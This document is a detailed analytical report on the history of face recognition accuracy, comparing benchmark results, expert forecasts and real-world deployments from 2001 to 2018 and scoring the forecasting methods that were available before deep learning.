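NIST set the best-documented goal in its Face Recognition Grand Challenge, which it issued after its 2002 test. In that test, the leading systems wrongly rejected about 20 of every 100 genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. NIST asked companies and universities to cut this tenfold, to 2 in 100. It gave developers a large set of images and then, in 2006, tested their programs on 50,000 images they had not seen. Jackson reported in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* that four algorithms reached the goal.

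Developers easily met the goal of a tenfold improvement on high-resolution laboratory portraits but narrowly missed it on visa photographs like those used in 2002. NIST's figures for 2006 give an error of 0.8% on the portraits, a 25-fold improvement, and 2.6% on the visa photographs, slightly less than an eightfold improvement. Phillips (2009) describes the gain as at least tenfold for frontal faces under controlled lighting.

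Experts also disagreed about what had produced the gain. In MIT Technology Review's *Better Face-Recognition Software*, Jonathon Phillips, who ran the tests, credited high-resolution images and three-dimensional face scans. A source in Route Fifty's *We can see clearly now* (2007) called 3-D cameras "a red herring" and credited software that had become better at working out a face's shape from a flat picture.

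The goal would have been a good forecast. A tenfold cut in four years means halving the error every 1.2 years. From 1997 to 2002 the error had halved roughly every 3.5 years, and extending that rate would have given an error of about 9% in 2006. But NIST had not predicted the gain. Phillips said in Live Science's *Feds* that the aim was to encourage improvement and to give decision makers reliable numbers, and a target can encourage improvement even if nobody expects developers to reach it. Jackson also dates the challenge to 2005, by which time developers may already have made part of the gain.

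### Acquisti's projection

The clearest projection from before the switch to deep learning is in written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Acquisti (2012), in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, told senators that error rates were halving about every two years and that mass real-time recognition would probably become feasible and affordable "within a few years".

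His confidence came partly from the 2011 experiments, which used a commercial program called PittPatt. In one, he and his colleagues compared photographs of 5,818 pseudonymous members of a dating site with about 111,000 faces from Facebook profiles in the same city. They had no list of correct answers, so at least five people judged the best match for each member. A majority of the judges accepted the match for 10.5% of members, and two-thirds or more accepted it for 6.3%. In another experiment they photographed 93 people on a college campus with a webcam and found Facebook pictures of about a third of them.

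Acquisti named four obstacles to recognising anyone, anywhere: the cost of computing, false matches between people who look alike, poor lighting and pose, and a shortage of identified photographs. He expected all four to shrink, but he gave a rate of improvement only for false matches. He took it from Phillips (2011), in *Improving Face Recognition Technology*, and it matches the 272-fold fall in errors since 1993 that he cites from the same article. If the fall took the 17 years to 2010, the halving time is

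17 / log₂(272) = 2.1 years

That record came from laboratory portraits and visa photographs. Acquisti said only that researchers were working on difficult lighting and poses. The number in his testimony therefore applied to the kind of picture that software already handled well.

The table applies the two-year rule to later results. The LFW rows extend Acquisti's projection to a benchmark he did not mention.

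| Test and period | Starting error | Error if halved every two years | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot searches, one developer, 2010 to October 2013 | 8.9% | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| Mugshot searches, best system, October 2013 to June 2018 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.23% |
| LFW, July 2012 to October 2013 | 6.70% | 4.3% | 3.67% |
| LFW, July 2012 to June 2014 | 6.70% | 3.4% | 0.85% |
| LFW, July 2012 to June 2015 | 6.70% | 2.4% | 0.23% |

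On mugshots, the rule was much too optimistic until 2013 and much too cautious afterwards. The two errors nearly cancel, because the best miss rate halved every 1.6 to 1.9 years over the whole period from 2010 to 2018. A long-run average can give a good eight-year forecast and still miss a slowdown and a speedup along the way. On LFW, the rule worked tolerably until the deep networks arrived, but its forecast was four times too high within a year and ten times too high within two.

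The projection also covered speed. On the hardware of the 2011 experiments, comparing one face with 280 million people would have taken more than four hours. In the webcast slides *Faces of Facebook*, Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman (2012) extrapolated this to under five minutes, or ten seconds on a larger rented cluster. Their 2014 article put Amazon's largest rentable computer at more than 30 times the power of their original setup, which would cut four hours to about eight minutes. Computing power was therefore on track to meet the projection, but a fast search is of little use if it returns too many of the wrong people.

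### The Janus targets

The closest thing to a numerical statement about everyday photographs comes from IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence services. Its Janus programme aimed to recognise people in ordinary videos and snapshots instead of mugshots. *Janus Proposers' Day* (Burge, 2013), presented to possible contractors on 13 June 2013, gave targets for three phases.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
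|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 18 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| People to recognise | 500 or more | 2,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| False match rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Genuine matches accepted | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Searches with the right person near the top | 95% in top 10 | 95% in top 10 | 95% in top 20 |

These targets show how much worse face verification was on everyday pictures than on visa photographs. In the second phase, IARPA allowed a system to reject 15% of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The best system of 2010 rejected 0.3% of genuine matches on visa photographs at the same false match rate, so IARPA was willing to accept fifty times as many wrong rejections on the harder pictures, several years later.

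Security Magazine's *Intelligence Agency Seeks to Upgrade Facial Recognition with 'Janus'* (2013) reported that the programme would start in April 2014 and run for four years. On that schedule the phases would end around October 2015, April 2017 and April 2018. Burge warned in the slides that the formal call for proposals would override them. An amendment to that call, IARPA's *Janus Program Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2013), confirms that the call contained a table of metrics and milestones by phase but does not repeat the accuracy figures.

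The targets have dates and numbers, but only IARPA's own tests can show whether contractors met them. In 2015 a small version of Google's FaceNet wrongly rejected 13.8% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, which is the level set for the second phase, about two years early. The comparison is rough because Google used its own test pictures and IARPA's contractors could combine many pictures of each person.

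Burge's ideas about method are more revealing. He suggested building a model of each face from many views, as film animators do, including its muscles and the physical properties of its skin. He told contractors they could use methods other than a 3-D head, and named two statistical techniques, support vector machines and tensor faces, as alternatives. This was nine months before DeepFace, and he did not mention neural networks. He was open to surprises, though, since he let contractors use graphics processors and ruled out proposals likely to bring only incremental gains.

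### What experts and reporters said

NIST's researchers had the best data for a forecast. Phillips and colleagues began their 2011 handbook chapter by reviewing twenty years of progress on studio-like portraits, and ended it by calling for experiments to explain, for example, why software recognises men more easily than women. They did not predict future accuracy in either passage.

In 2007 Ralph Gross of Carnegie Mellon, later one of Acquisti's co-authors, told MIT Technology Review that software was a long way from being able to find a particular person through a city's webcams. At a workshop in December 2011, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, showed a clip from the science-fiction film *Minority Report*, and a speaker said its technology "isn't that far off". Acquisti (2011) was more careful in *Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality*. He thought recognising everyone everywhere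 was not yet feasible, but expected most of the limits to keep fading.

The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 prompted more statements about face recognition, because the police had pictures of the two suspects and automatic matching had not identified them. Klontz and Jain (2013), in *A Case Study on Unconstrained Facial Recognition Using the Boston Marathon Bombings*, called the investigation a missed opportunity and ran three commercial systems on the suspects' pictures to see how mature the technology was. Accuracy on partly hidden faces could be as low as 50%, according to PBS's *The Limits of Facial Recognition*, which drew on work in Anil Jain's laboratory. Johnson (2013), in *Video analysis software becomes more usable for police*, quoted Jain as expecting "significant gains" in recognising faces in video within five years. Jain expected these gains to come from better cameras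 and from combining partial views into a 3-D portrait.

That August, Charlie Savage of the New York Times reported on a US government project to recognise faces in crowds. A researcher he spoke to thought this was at least five years away. NOVA Next's *Government Facial Recognition Plans May Be Hindered by Neuroscience* suggested that computers might not pick faces out of a crowd accurately until scientists better understood how people do it.

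| Date | Source | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | NIST, in Jackson | Cut errors tenfold from 2002 | A target. Reached on laboratory portraits, nearly reached on visa photographs |
| 2007 | Gross, in MIT Technology Review | Searching a city's webcams is a long way off | No date, so no score |
| Dec 2011 | Speaker at the FTC | *Minority Report* technology is not far off | No date, so no score |
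| July 2012 | Acquisti | Errors halve every two years | About right for mugshots over eight years, far too cautious for LFW after 2013 |
| July 2012 | Acquisti | Mass recognition is feasible in a few years | Too vague to score exactly |
| Apr 2013 | Jain, in Johnson | Significant gains in video within five years | Right, but the gain came within one year |
| June 2013 | Burge | 85% of genuine matches accepted at stricter and stricter settings | A target, which only IARPA's tests can score |
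| Aug 2013 | Researcher quoted by Savage | Recognition in crowds is five or more years off | No stated accuracy, so no clear score |
| Aug 2013 | NOVA Next | Computers may first need a better theory of human vision | Wrong for face verification, untested here for crowds |

Jain's estimate comes closest to the event. Less than a year after he spoke, DeepFace cut the error on YouTube Faces, a benchmark of the kind of material he was discussing, from 20.3% to 8.6%. He was right about the direction, but if that counts as a significant gain, his estimate was about four years too late.

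None of these people predicted a sudden gain, and no dated forecast of one turned up in the testimony, programme documents and press reports of those years. This is only modest evidence that nobody expected one, because the people best placed to expect it may have had strong reasons to keep quiet. A March 2014 article in MIT Technology Review noted that Facebook had set up a research group in 2013 to explore deep learning. Investing in a method shows that a company expects something from it, but not how much or how soon.

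### What people said afterwards

Surprise expressed after a result can reveal what someone had expected, though it is not a forecast. After DeepFace cut the error rate by more than a quarter, its lead author, Yaniv Taigman, said, "You normally don't see that sort of improvement". History of Information's *DeepFace, Facial Verification Software Developed at Facebook, Approaches Human Ability* reproduces the article that quotes him.

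His remark doesn't fit the results on LFW. The leading system of May 2013 cut the previous best error by 28%, and the one of October 2013 cut it by another 24%. DeepFace cut it by 28%, so researchers had seen similar improvements twice in the year before. His remark fits YouTube Faces much better, though he was also promoting his own work to a reporter. Neeraj Kumar, who had held the LFW record in 2009 with his attribute and simile classifiers, sounded less surprised. He bet that much of the gain came from using huge amounts of outside data in a much larger model.

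Other experts saw a continuing trend. In a 2014 article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Phillips repeated that errors on mugshot-style pictures had halved every two years from 1993 to 2010. Gross, far more optimistic than in 2007, now thought that software would identify strangers on the street "probably within the next five years". The article describes DeepFace's result, but the reason Gross gave was that face recognition had improved for two decades and he saw no reason to expect that to stop.

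Patrick Grother, who ran the main industry test at NIST, said in 2018 that convolutional networks "didn't exist five years ago." Researchers had applied them to faces since the late 1990s, so he was wrong, but his remark is useful as evidence of surprise because it suggests he was barely aware of the method in 2013. It is weak evidence of what specialists in neural networks expected, because NIST's staff see mainly what companies submit.

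Even in 2018, some experts still described progress as steady. Grother and Brian Martin of the supplier IDEMIA told Route Fifty that face recognition was improving at the speed of Moore's Law, if not faster. Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, happens to match the old two-year halving time, but NIST's mugshot results from 2013 to 2018 had improved almost twice as fast.

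### How the record misleads

Targets are easy to mistake for predictions, especially when developers reach them. The developers of the US government's crowd-scanning system also had a target, which was 80% to 90% accuracy at 100 metres. A government laboratory tested the system and officials judged it not ready, according to Biometric Update's *Disclosures show crowd-scanning facial recognition system tested by U.S*. Newspapers covered NIST's public report of its own success, but the public learned of this failure only because a privacy advocate obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. A list of targets compiled from press coverage would make official goals look more reliable than they were.

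Companies' promises are less reliable still, because they help to sell products. In December 2013 FacialNetwork.com announced NameTag, an app that would identify strangers through Google's computerised glasses. The app existed only as a test version, and Google had already said that it would not approve such apps. In Johnson's article, the chief executive of the video company 3VR compared his face recognition system to having "a policeman on every corner", while the police departments of San Jose and San Francisco said they did not use the technology. Biometric Update cited a specific market forecast, that sales would grow from $1.92 billion in 2013 to $6.5 billion in 2018. But sales can grow without any gain in accuracy, so the forecast doesn't help here.

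Memorable statements also survive better than dull or mistaken ones. In 2020, after reading about Clearview AI, a company that searches for faces among pictures from the web, Charlie Savage recalled that the researcher in his 2013 article had said "5+ years off but coming" (*Charlie Savage's Twitter Archive*). He would have had little reason to bring up the estimate if the technology had not arrived. A fairer method is to pick the sources first, such as every survey and every congressional hearing from 2003 to 2013, and to record even those that contain no forecast.

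Numbers also change as people repeat them. The 2011 handbook chapter puts the fall in errors over twenty years at three orders of magnitude (a thousandfold), but NIST's figures from 1993 to 2010 give about 260-fold. Acquisti and colleagues' webcast slides describe the fall from 54% to 0.3% as almost three orders of magnitude, but it is 180-fold. An undated report by AFCEA, an association for military and government technology, quotes Grother as saying that the error rate, as low as 0.5% for the top five products, was perhaps 50 or 60 times lower than in 2010. That would put the 2010 error at 25% to 30%, but NIST's figures show that the best system that year failed to rank the right person first only 5% to 8% of the time. He may have meant a different measure, and nobody can use the remark to estimate the pace of progress without knowing which one.

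## How to compare the benchmark gains with real use

Few people before 2014 made forecasts precise enough to score, but police forces, border agencies and companies were already trying face recognition, and their trials and products are evidence of what worked. Comparing the dates of those trials and products with the benchmark error rates shows whether the benchmark gains mattered outside the laboratory, and how much warning someone who watched only deployments would have had.

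### What to record

A date alone is not much use, because a press release, a three-month trial and a permanent service can all be listed as "face recognition arrives". Each entry should record which of these it was, when and why it ended, and whether the people in front of the camera were cooperating. It should also give the share of people the system recognised and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

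The comparison also depends on whether the testers knew which wanted people were in the crowd. Nobody knows this for an ordinary crowd, so a system that raises no correct alarm may have missed ten suspects or had none to find. The better trials solve this by having volunteers play the suspects.

### Trials before deep learning

In January 2001, police at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, photographed everyone entering the stadium and compared the faces with a database of criminals. Police said the system helped identify 19 people with outstanding warrants, according to Vice's *That Time the Super Bowl Secretly Used Facial Recognition Software on Fans*. Civil liberties experts quoted in the ACLU's *Firm Defends "Snooper Bowl" Technology* (2001) said it caught only a handful of pickpockets and ticket scalpers. Neither account gives a hit rate.

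Tampa then accepted a free one-year trial, and on 29 June police began scanning people on a street in the Ybor City district. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which opposed the cameras, obtained the operators' logs under Florida's open-records law. According to the ACLU's *Drawing a Blank*, the system never correctly identified anyone in its database, and some of its false matches confused men with women. Police suspended it on 11 August. According to Reason's *Fake IDs* (2002), they said that police districts had been redrawn and too many new officers would need training. The article also quotes a co-author of the ACLU report calling reliable face recognition "science fiction".

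The German trial was much better designed. From October 2006 to January 2007 the Bundeskriminalamt, the federal criminal police, tested three suppliers' systems at Mainz railway station, using 200 commuters as the people to find. The best result under real conditions was a recognition rate of over 60% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, according to *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, a summary by the European Crime Prevention Network. At that rate the system flagged about 23 innocent people each day, which implies some 23,000 passers-by. Schneier's *Face Recognition Test Results* (2007) gives 60% as the best figure and 30% as the average, while *Löchrige Gesichtskontrolle*, a German magazine article, puts the best at 70%. Performance varied with the light, which probably explains some of the disagreement. The Bundeskriminalamt itself concluded in *Photograph-Based Searches*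 that the method works in crowds only when conditions, above all lighting, are right.

These numbers are much worse than those from the government test of the same year, in which the best system rejected 0.8% of genuine pairs of laboratory portraits at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. But the station test was far stricter, and its conditions were darker and less orderly. The Mainz systems compared each passer-by with 200 faces, so a false alarm for one passer-by in 1,000 required a false match rate of about 1 in 200,000 per comparison.

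After the Boston Marathon bombing, Klontz and Jain (2013) tested face searches on pictures of the suspects. According to Taigman and colleagues, they hid six web pictures of the suspects among a million mugshots and searched with five faces from the investigation, with and without narrowing the search by demographic details. One of the three commercial systems ranked the younger brother first for one of the pictures. The older brother, who wore sunglasses, was much harder to find. The result for the younger brother was better than the investigation itself managed, but a detective who didn't already know who the suspects were would not have known which of the top-ranked faces to believe.

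### Early uses that worked

Border gates were already using software of the same generation. Britain opened its first passport gates in 2008, when the best system on LFW got more than a fifth of its pairs wrong. A gate makes the problem easy because the traveller stands still and faces a camera in good light, and the software makes one comparison. On visa photographs, which are similarly controlled, the best system of 2010 rejected only 0.3% of genuine pairs.

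Convenience mattered too. BSRBCC's *Why face recognition and not fingerprint recognition?*, a page on German border checks, says that passports already held a face image on their chip but had stored fingerprints only since November 2007.

Facebook started suggesting names for faces in users' photographs in December 2010, more than three years before DeepFace, but published no error rate for the feature. Moderate accuracy was enough, because the software chose mainly among a user's friends and users could dismiss a wrong suggestion with one click. By November 2014, Taigman and colleagues were presenting tag suggestions as the application of DeepFace. The improvement went into an existing product, so a timeline of launches would not show it.

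### Uses after the switch

Apple introduced Face ID, which unlocks a phone when its owner looks at it, in November 2017. The phone projects a pattern of infrared dots to measure the shape of the face, and neural networks compare the result with the one stored during setup. Apple put the chance that a random stranger could unlock the phone at 1 in a million, but did not publish how often it rejects its owner. Earlier phones could already unlock with a face. Face ID made the method secure enough for payments, partly through new sensors, so the advance cannot be credited to neural networks alone.

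In late 2018, airlines and the US government began a pilot in which a camera at the gate replaces the boarding pass and records the passenger's departure. To estimate the system's accuracy, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, used real border photographs to build 567 simulated flights, each with 420 passengers. They then searched these flights for matches to 132,931 pictures of departing travellers, with the threshold set so that one in 3,333 people not on a flight would wrongly match a passenger.

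| Software | Submitted | Travellers missed, one stored photograph each |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, earlier version | June 2018 | 18.85% |
| IDEMIA | June 2018 | 8.13% |
| NEC, later version | October 2018 | 1.29% |
| Microsoft | October 2018 | 0.71% |
| VisionLabs | February 2021 | 0.13% |

The error rate halved every 11 months, on average, between Microsoft's result and that of VisionLabs, a developer in the later test. With an average of six stored photographs per traveller, the best system boarded 545 of the 567 flights without failing to recognise any passenger. NIST cautioned that the study did not test cameras, which strongly affect the result.

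In August 2017 German police again began testing live face recognition at a railway station, Berlin Südkreuz. The Federal Police ran three systems for a year, beginning with 312 volunteers whose transponders recorded when they passed. Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), a government reply to questions in parliament, reports that the individual systems found 68.5% of volunteers on average in the first six months. Combining them raised this to 76.7%, with false alarms for 0.67% of passers-by.

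Progress over the eleven years since Mainz is clearer in the second half of the trial, which included a setting that raised an alarm only when all three systems agreed. Its hit rate was about two thirds, close to Mainz's best, but its false alarm rate was 0.00018%, or about 1 in 550,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 at Mainz. The station's test cameras recorded about 26,000 people a day, so this setting would raise about one false alarm every three weeks. The setting that accepted an alarm from any one system found over 80% of volunteers, with about 88 false alarms a day.

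The comparison with Mainz overstates the newer systems' improvement. The second half of the newer test used reference pictures taken by the station's own cameras, and the members of parliament who asked the questions objected that pictures from elsewhere would have been a fairer test. Requiring agreement among three systems would also have cut false alarms in 2007, though it would have cut hits as well. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the police of making the results look better than they were. Even so, the gain was probably mostly in fewer false alarms, which a comparison of hit rates alone would have missed.

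The timeline so far looks like this.

| Start | Use | What people did | Published result | Deep learning era? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2001 | Super Bowl, Tampa | Walked through gates, unaware | 19 identified, by the police's count | No |
| June 2001 | Street cameras, Tampa | Walked past | No correct match in the logs | No |
| Oct 2006 | Mainz station | Walked past | Over 60% found, 0.1% false alarms | No |
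| 2008 | British passport gates | Stood still, faced camera | 0.3% rejected in a 2010 test on visa photographs | No |
| Dec 2010 | Facebook tagging | Posed or not, in snapshots | None | No, then yes |
| 2013 | Boston experiment | Walked past, one in sunglasses | One suspect ranked first once | No |
| Aug 2017 | Südkreuz station | Walked past | 76.7% found, 0.67% false alarms | Yes |
| Nov 2017 | Face ID | Looked at own phone | 1 in a million strangers accepted, by Apple's estimate | Yes |
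| Late 2018 | US flight boarding | Faced camera | 0.71% missed in simulation, best 2018 software tested | Yes |

### Why use runs ahead of a benchmark or behind it

Passport gates were in use years before the gains on LFW because the operator controlled the picture and the traveller wanted to be recognised. In Mainz the operator could control neither the picture nor the traveller's cooperation. EUCPN's summary suggests placing something eye-catching near the cameras so that people look towards them. It also predicts that entry checks, where people pass one at a time, would reliably catch most of those on a list. Changing the entrance in these ways could improve accuracy more than a year or two of software progress.

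The kind of picture can affect accuracy more than the size of the search. NIST's best system of 2013 ranked the right person first in about 96% of searches among 1.6 million mugshots, but Taigman and colleagues report that it did so in only 56.7% of searches among 4,249 people from LFW.

How accurate a system must be before anyone will use it depends on how much error is tolerable. A user can fix a wrong tag with a click, and a traveller rejected by a gate can walk to a desk. A false alarm at a station can lead an officer to stop an innocent person. Officers also have to act on alarms quickly, because a suspect may be too far away to find after a minute, according to EUCPN's summary.

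Such a requirement can turn steady progress into a sudden change in use. A 2007 US law set the authorities a target of verifying 97% of travellers' departures. NEC supplied the US border matching service. In the simulated boarding test, its June 2018 software would have missed that target by a wide margin, but its October version passed. A graph of whether the software met the target would show a jump in 2018, four years after the jump on LFW, but the 2018 jump would mostly reflect one supplier catching up with others.

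Law and public opinion can stop a working system or keep it going, so the dates when systems are introduced or shut down are weak evidence about error rates. Facebook offered no automatic face recognition in EU countries in 2014, when it had the most talked-about system in the world, and it shut the feature down everywhere in 2021. In December 2017 Germany's interior minister wanted face recognition at stations and airports nationwide if the second Südkreuz test succeeded (Associated Press, *Germany extends facial recognition test at rail station*, 2017). The police judged the test a success, but in November 2018 the government still had not decided. A later amendment in the Bundestag would add a section on "biometric detection in real time" to the Federal Police bill. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live cameras unlawfully, mainly because the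 rules left officers too much discretion and the force had not properly assessed the risks.

### Did the LFW gains carry over?

Several groups checked whether harder tests showed the same steep gains as LFW. Separating the level of performance from the gain helps, because a system that is 99.5% accurate on LFW may be much less accurate elsewhere and still be far better than any earlier system.

Zhou and colleagues at Megvii, the Chinese company that runs Face++, give the clearest evidence on the level of performance in real use. They built a test that imitated an identity check on Chinese people and fixed the false match rate at 1 in 100,000. The system that had scored 99.50% on LFW accepted only 66% of genuine pairs, too few for the application.

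The paper gives three reasons why the system did not match its LFW accuracy on this test. The training pictures came from the web and mostly showed celebrities, who are young, smiling and made up. Identity checks often compare pictures taken years apart, which such a collection rarely includes. And the test required a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, far lower than LFW can measure. Ten people also judged the pairs that the system got wrong and solved 90% of them on average. That suggests a large gap between software and people, but overstates it somewhat, because the people did not have to meet the same false match rate. The paper gives no score for an older system on the same pictures, so the size of the gain in real use is unknown.

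In *The MegaFace Benchmark*, Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues tested what happens when a search includes many more strangers. They collected about a million Flickr photographs of 690,572 people to serve as "distractors", faces of people other than the one sought. They added one picture of a known person, searched with another picture of that person, and counted how often the right picture came first. They released the challenge in September 2015 and gave groups three weeks to finish.

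With ten distractors, which they consider equivalent to LFW, the leading systems all scored above 95%. With a million, they spread out.

| System | Training photographs | Celebrities ranked first | People at different ages ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceN, large | 18.4 million | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| FaceNet (newer version) | over 500 million | 70.5% | 74.6% |
| FaceAll | 839,000 | 64.8% | 25.0% |
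| BareBonesFR | 365,000 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| FaceN, small | 494,000 | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The two older methods run for comparison scored below 10%. One of them, a statistical model called Joint Bayes, learned from 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, and the small FaceN model learned from a set of the same size. With equal amounts of data, FaceN found the right celebrity at least six times as often. This exaggerates the advance, because the comparison methods were simple and the strongest hand-designed systems of 2013 were not tested.

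Wrong labels in MegaFace made systems look much less accurate than they were. *ArcFace* (2018) reported 81.03% on the celebrity test with a million distractors, which looks like slow progress from the 2015 leader's 73.3%. *ArcFace*'s developers then cleaned the test by hand, and the score rose to 98.35%, so wrong labels had caused more than nine tenths of the apparent misses. If they lowered the 2015 leader's score by as many points, its true miss rate was about 9% rather than 27%. *KappaFace* (2022) reported 98.77% on the cleaned set, which left little room for improvement there either.

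The best before-and-after numbers come from IJB-A, a set of pictures and videos of 500 people made for IARPA's Janus programme. *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (Klare, Klein and colleagues, 2015) describes how people marked every face by hand to avoid the bias towards frontal views that LFW's automatic face detector had caused. This kept profiles and half-hidden faces in the set. The test also pairs different people only if they have the same sex and similar skin colour.

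Their baseline was a matcher available to the US government and designed for uncontrolled pictures, which they judged competitive with the best published work. The table's later figures are for neural networks and come from *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (2017), which introduced the last system listed.

| System | Date | Genuine pairs rejected, false match rate 1 in 100 | Rejected, 1 in 1,000 |
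|---|---|---|---|
| Government matcher | June 2015 | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| Network for large-scale search | July 2015 | 26.7% | 48.6% |
| DeepFR, also called VGG-Face | 2015 | 19.5% | 39.6% |
| Template adaptation | March 2016 | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| L2-constrained softmax | March 2017 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the share of genuine pairs rejected halved 4.3 times between the government matcher and the last system. Among the neural networks alone, it halved about every six months, roughly the pace on LFW in the year after DeepID2. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the 2017 system accepted 90.9% of genuine pairs. That exceeded, about a year early, the 85% target IARPA had set in advance for the last phase of Janus, though the test used 500 people instead of the planned 10,000.

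The 2017 system scored 99.78% on LFW, 0.01 percentage points above Baidu's score of June 2015. Over nearly the same period, rejections on IJB-A fell to about a ninth of the first network's figure. This is further evidence that LFW scores levelled off because the test had become too easy. *About Face* (2021), a survey of face recognition tests, reports that NIST ran the IJB-A challenge and its larger successors until the end of 2017.

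The IJB-A data support a large gain and a fast pace afterwards, but they cannot show that the switch to deep learning was a discontinuity. They include only one baseline for older software, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The government matcher may also have been several years old.

### What a watcher of deployments would have seen

The dates of use show no clear jump. Cameras were tried on crowds in 2001, 2006 and 2017, and each trial ended in an argument about whether the system worked. Gates, phone unlocking and tagging all existed before deep learning, so the later versions replaced older ones. Face ID and the boarding pilot make 2017 and 2018 look busier, but two launches three to four years after DeepFace are weak evidence of when the underlying ability changed.

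Someone in early 2014 with only this record would reasonably have concluded that face recognition worked when people stood still and faced the camera, and that it would struggle in crowds for a long time. That conclusion soon went out of date. The results from Tampa and Mainz gave them no reason to expect that errors on difficult pictures would fall by half every few months, and extending the list of launches would have led them to predict more gates.

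Facebook's tagging feature was the one useful clue, more because of the data it collected than because of how well it recognised people. Every photograph in which users named their friends was a labelled training example of the kind that DeepFace later used. A forecaster who asked in 2012 which company had the most photographs of named faces would have identified a likely place for the advance, but not its date or size.

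## How to score the forecasting methods

At the end of 2013, a forecaster could draw on years of benchmark scores, NIST's published tests, statements by experts and the first results from neural networks, as well as trials and product launches. A backtest applies each method to the data available at a cut-off date and measures how far the forecast was from what happened. The rules have to be set before scoring, because anyone who already knows the outcome can pick dates and measures that favour a particular method.

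### The rules

The main cut-off is 31 December 2013, less than three months before Face++ reported the first deep network to take the LFW record. A second cut-off, 31 December 2010, shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on the date.

There are two outcomes to forecast. The first is the lowest error rate on LFW in mid-2015, which was Tencent's 0.35%. The second is the share of NIST's June 2018 searches among 1.6 million mugshots that failed to rank the right person first, which was 0.23%.

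The score is the distance between forecast and outcome, counted in halvings:

score = |log₂(forecast / actual)|

A forecast's score is the number of halvings or doublings between it and the actual error rate, so a perfect forecast scores 0. If the actual error rate is 0.5%, forecasts of 2% and 0.125% both score 2. Scoring in percentage points would hide most of the differences, since forecasts of 1% and 2% for LFW would both miss by less than two points.

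Baidu reported an LFW error of 0.23% in June 2015. Using that as the outcome adds about 0.6 to every LFW score below and leaves their order unchanged.

The score covers only the size of the jump. A method passes on timing if it would have led a forecaster to name a date for the speed-up within a year of June 2014. It passes on cause if it pointed to neural networks trained on large collections of labelled faces.

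NIST tested software in October 2013 but did not publish the results until May 2014. At the end of 2013, the public could not have known that the best miss rate was 4.1%, or that progress on mugshots had slowed. The latest public figure was a miss rate of 8%, reported as a 92% success rate in the 2010 report by Grother and colleagues. The main calculations start from 4.1% because NIST measured it on the same photographs as the 2018 result. They show what someone inside NIST could have forecast. A second set starts from 8% and uses only public information.

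### No change

The simplest forecast is that the record will stay where it is. On LFW, that forecast is 3.67%, which scores 3.4. On NIST's mugshots, it is 4.1%, which scores 4.2. Using only public figures, the NIST forecast is 8%, which scores 5.1.

Nobody would seriously have forecast zero progress, but the scores for that forecast are a useful baseline. They equal the number of halvings that took place, so a method that scores 3.4 on LFW does no better than forecasting zero progress.

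### The recent trend

Most people would extend the latest stretch of progress. The LFW error halved every 1.9 years between October 2009 and October 2013. Carrying that forward 20 months gives

3.67% × 2^(−1.67 / 1.93) = 2.0%

which is almost six times the actual 0.35%, a score of 2.5. (Dating the last record by its conference, in December 2013, gives 2.2% and a score of 2.6.)

The score depends heavily on when the forecaster checks the answer.

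| Date checked | Forecast error | Actual error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2014 | 3.0% | 2.55% | 0.2 |
| End of June 2014 | 2.9% | 0.85% | 1.8 |
| December 2014 | 2.4% | 0.53% | 2.2 |
| Mid-2015 | 2.0% | 0.35% | 2.5 |

At the end of May, when the results page included both DeepFace and DeepID, extrapolating the recent trend had worked very well. DeepFace had cut the previous best error by more than a quarter, and extending the earlier trend would have predicted most of that reduction. The forecast failed a month later with the results from GaussianFace and DeepID2.

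On the NIST mugshots the recent trend did worse. NEC's miss rate fell 1.4-fold between the 2010 and 2013 tests, the best gain among the four developers that NIST could compare. At that pace, the 4.1% miss rate would have fallen to 2.7% by June 2018. The actual rate was nearly twelve times lower than that forecast, which gives a score of 3.5.

A forecaster limited to public figures would have got a much better answer from the same method than one who knew about the 2013 test. The latest pace NIST had published was for visa photographs, where the error rate fell from 2.6% to 0.3% between 2006 and 2010, halving every 1.3 years. Starting from 8% in 2010, that pace gives 0.09% for June 2018, which is about two and a half times too low and scores 1.4.

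### The long-run trend

Instead of the latest interval, a forecaster could use the longest run of results on unchanged photographs, NIST's visa series from 2002 to 2010. The error fell from 20% to 0.3%, or one halving every 1.32 years. Applied to the 4.1% of October 2013, that pace gives

4.1% × 2^(−4.67 / 1.32) = 0.35%

The actual 0.23% is 0.6 halvings away, the best score of any method on either outcome.

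The same pace applied to LFW gives a forecast of 1.5% for mid-2015 and a score of 2.1. That score is slightly better than the one from LFW's own trend, but the forecast is still more than four times too high. With only public figures, the NIST forecast becomes 0.10%, which is too low by 1.2 halvings.

### Expert statements

Acquisti's testimony of July 2012, that errors were halving about every two years, is the only statement made before the cut-off that gives a number for both outcomes. Extrapolating that rate gives 2.1% for LFW (score 2.6) and 0.81% for the mugshots (score 1.8). Starting from the 8% error rate of 2010 instead, it gives 0.45% for the mugshots (score 1.0), which beats the long-run trend on the same information.

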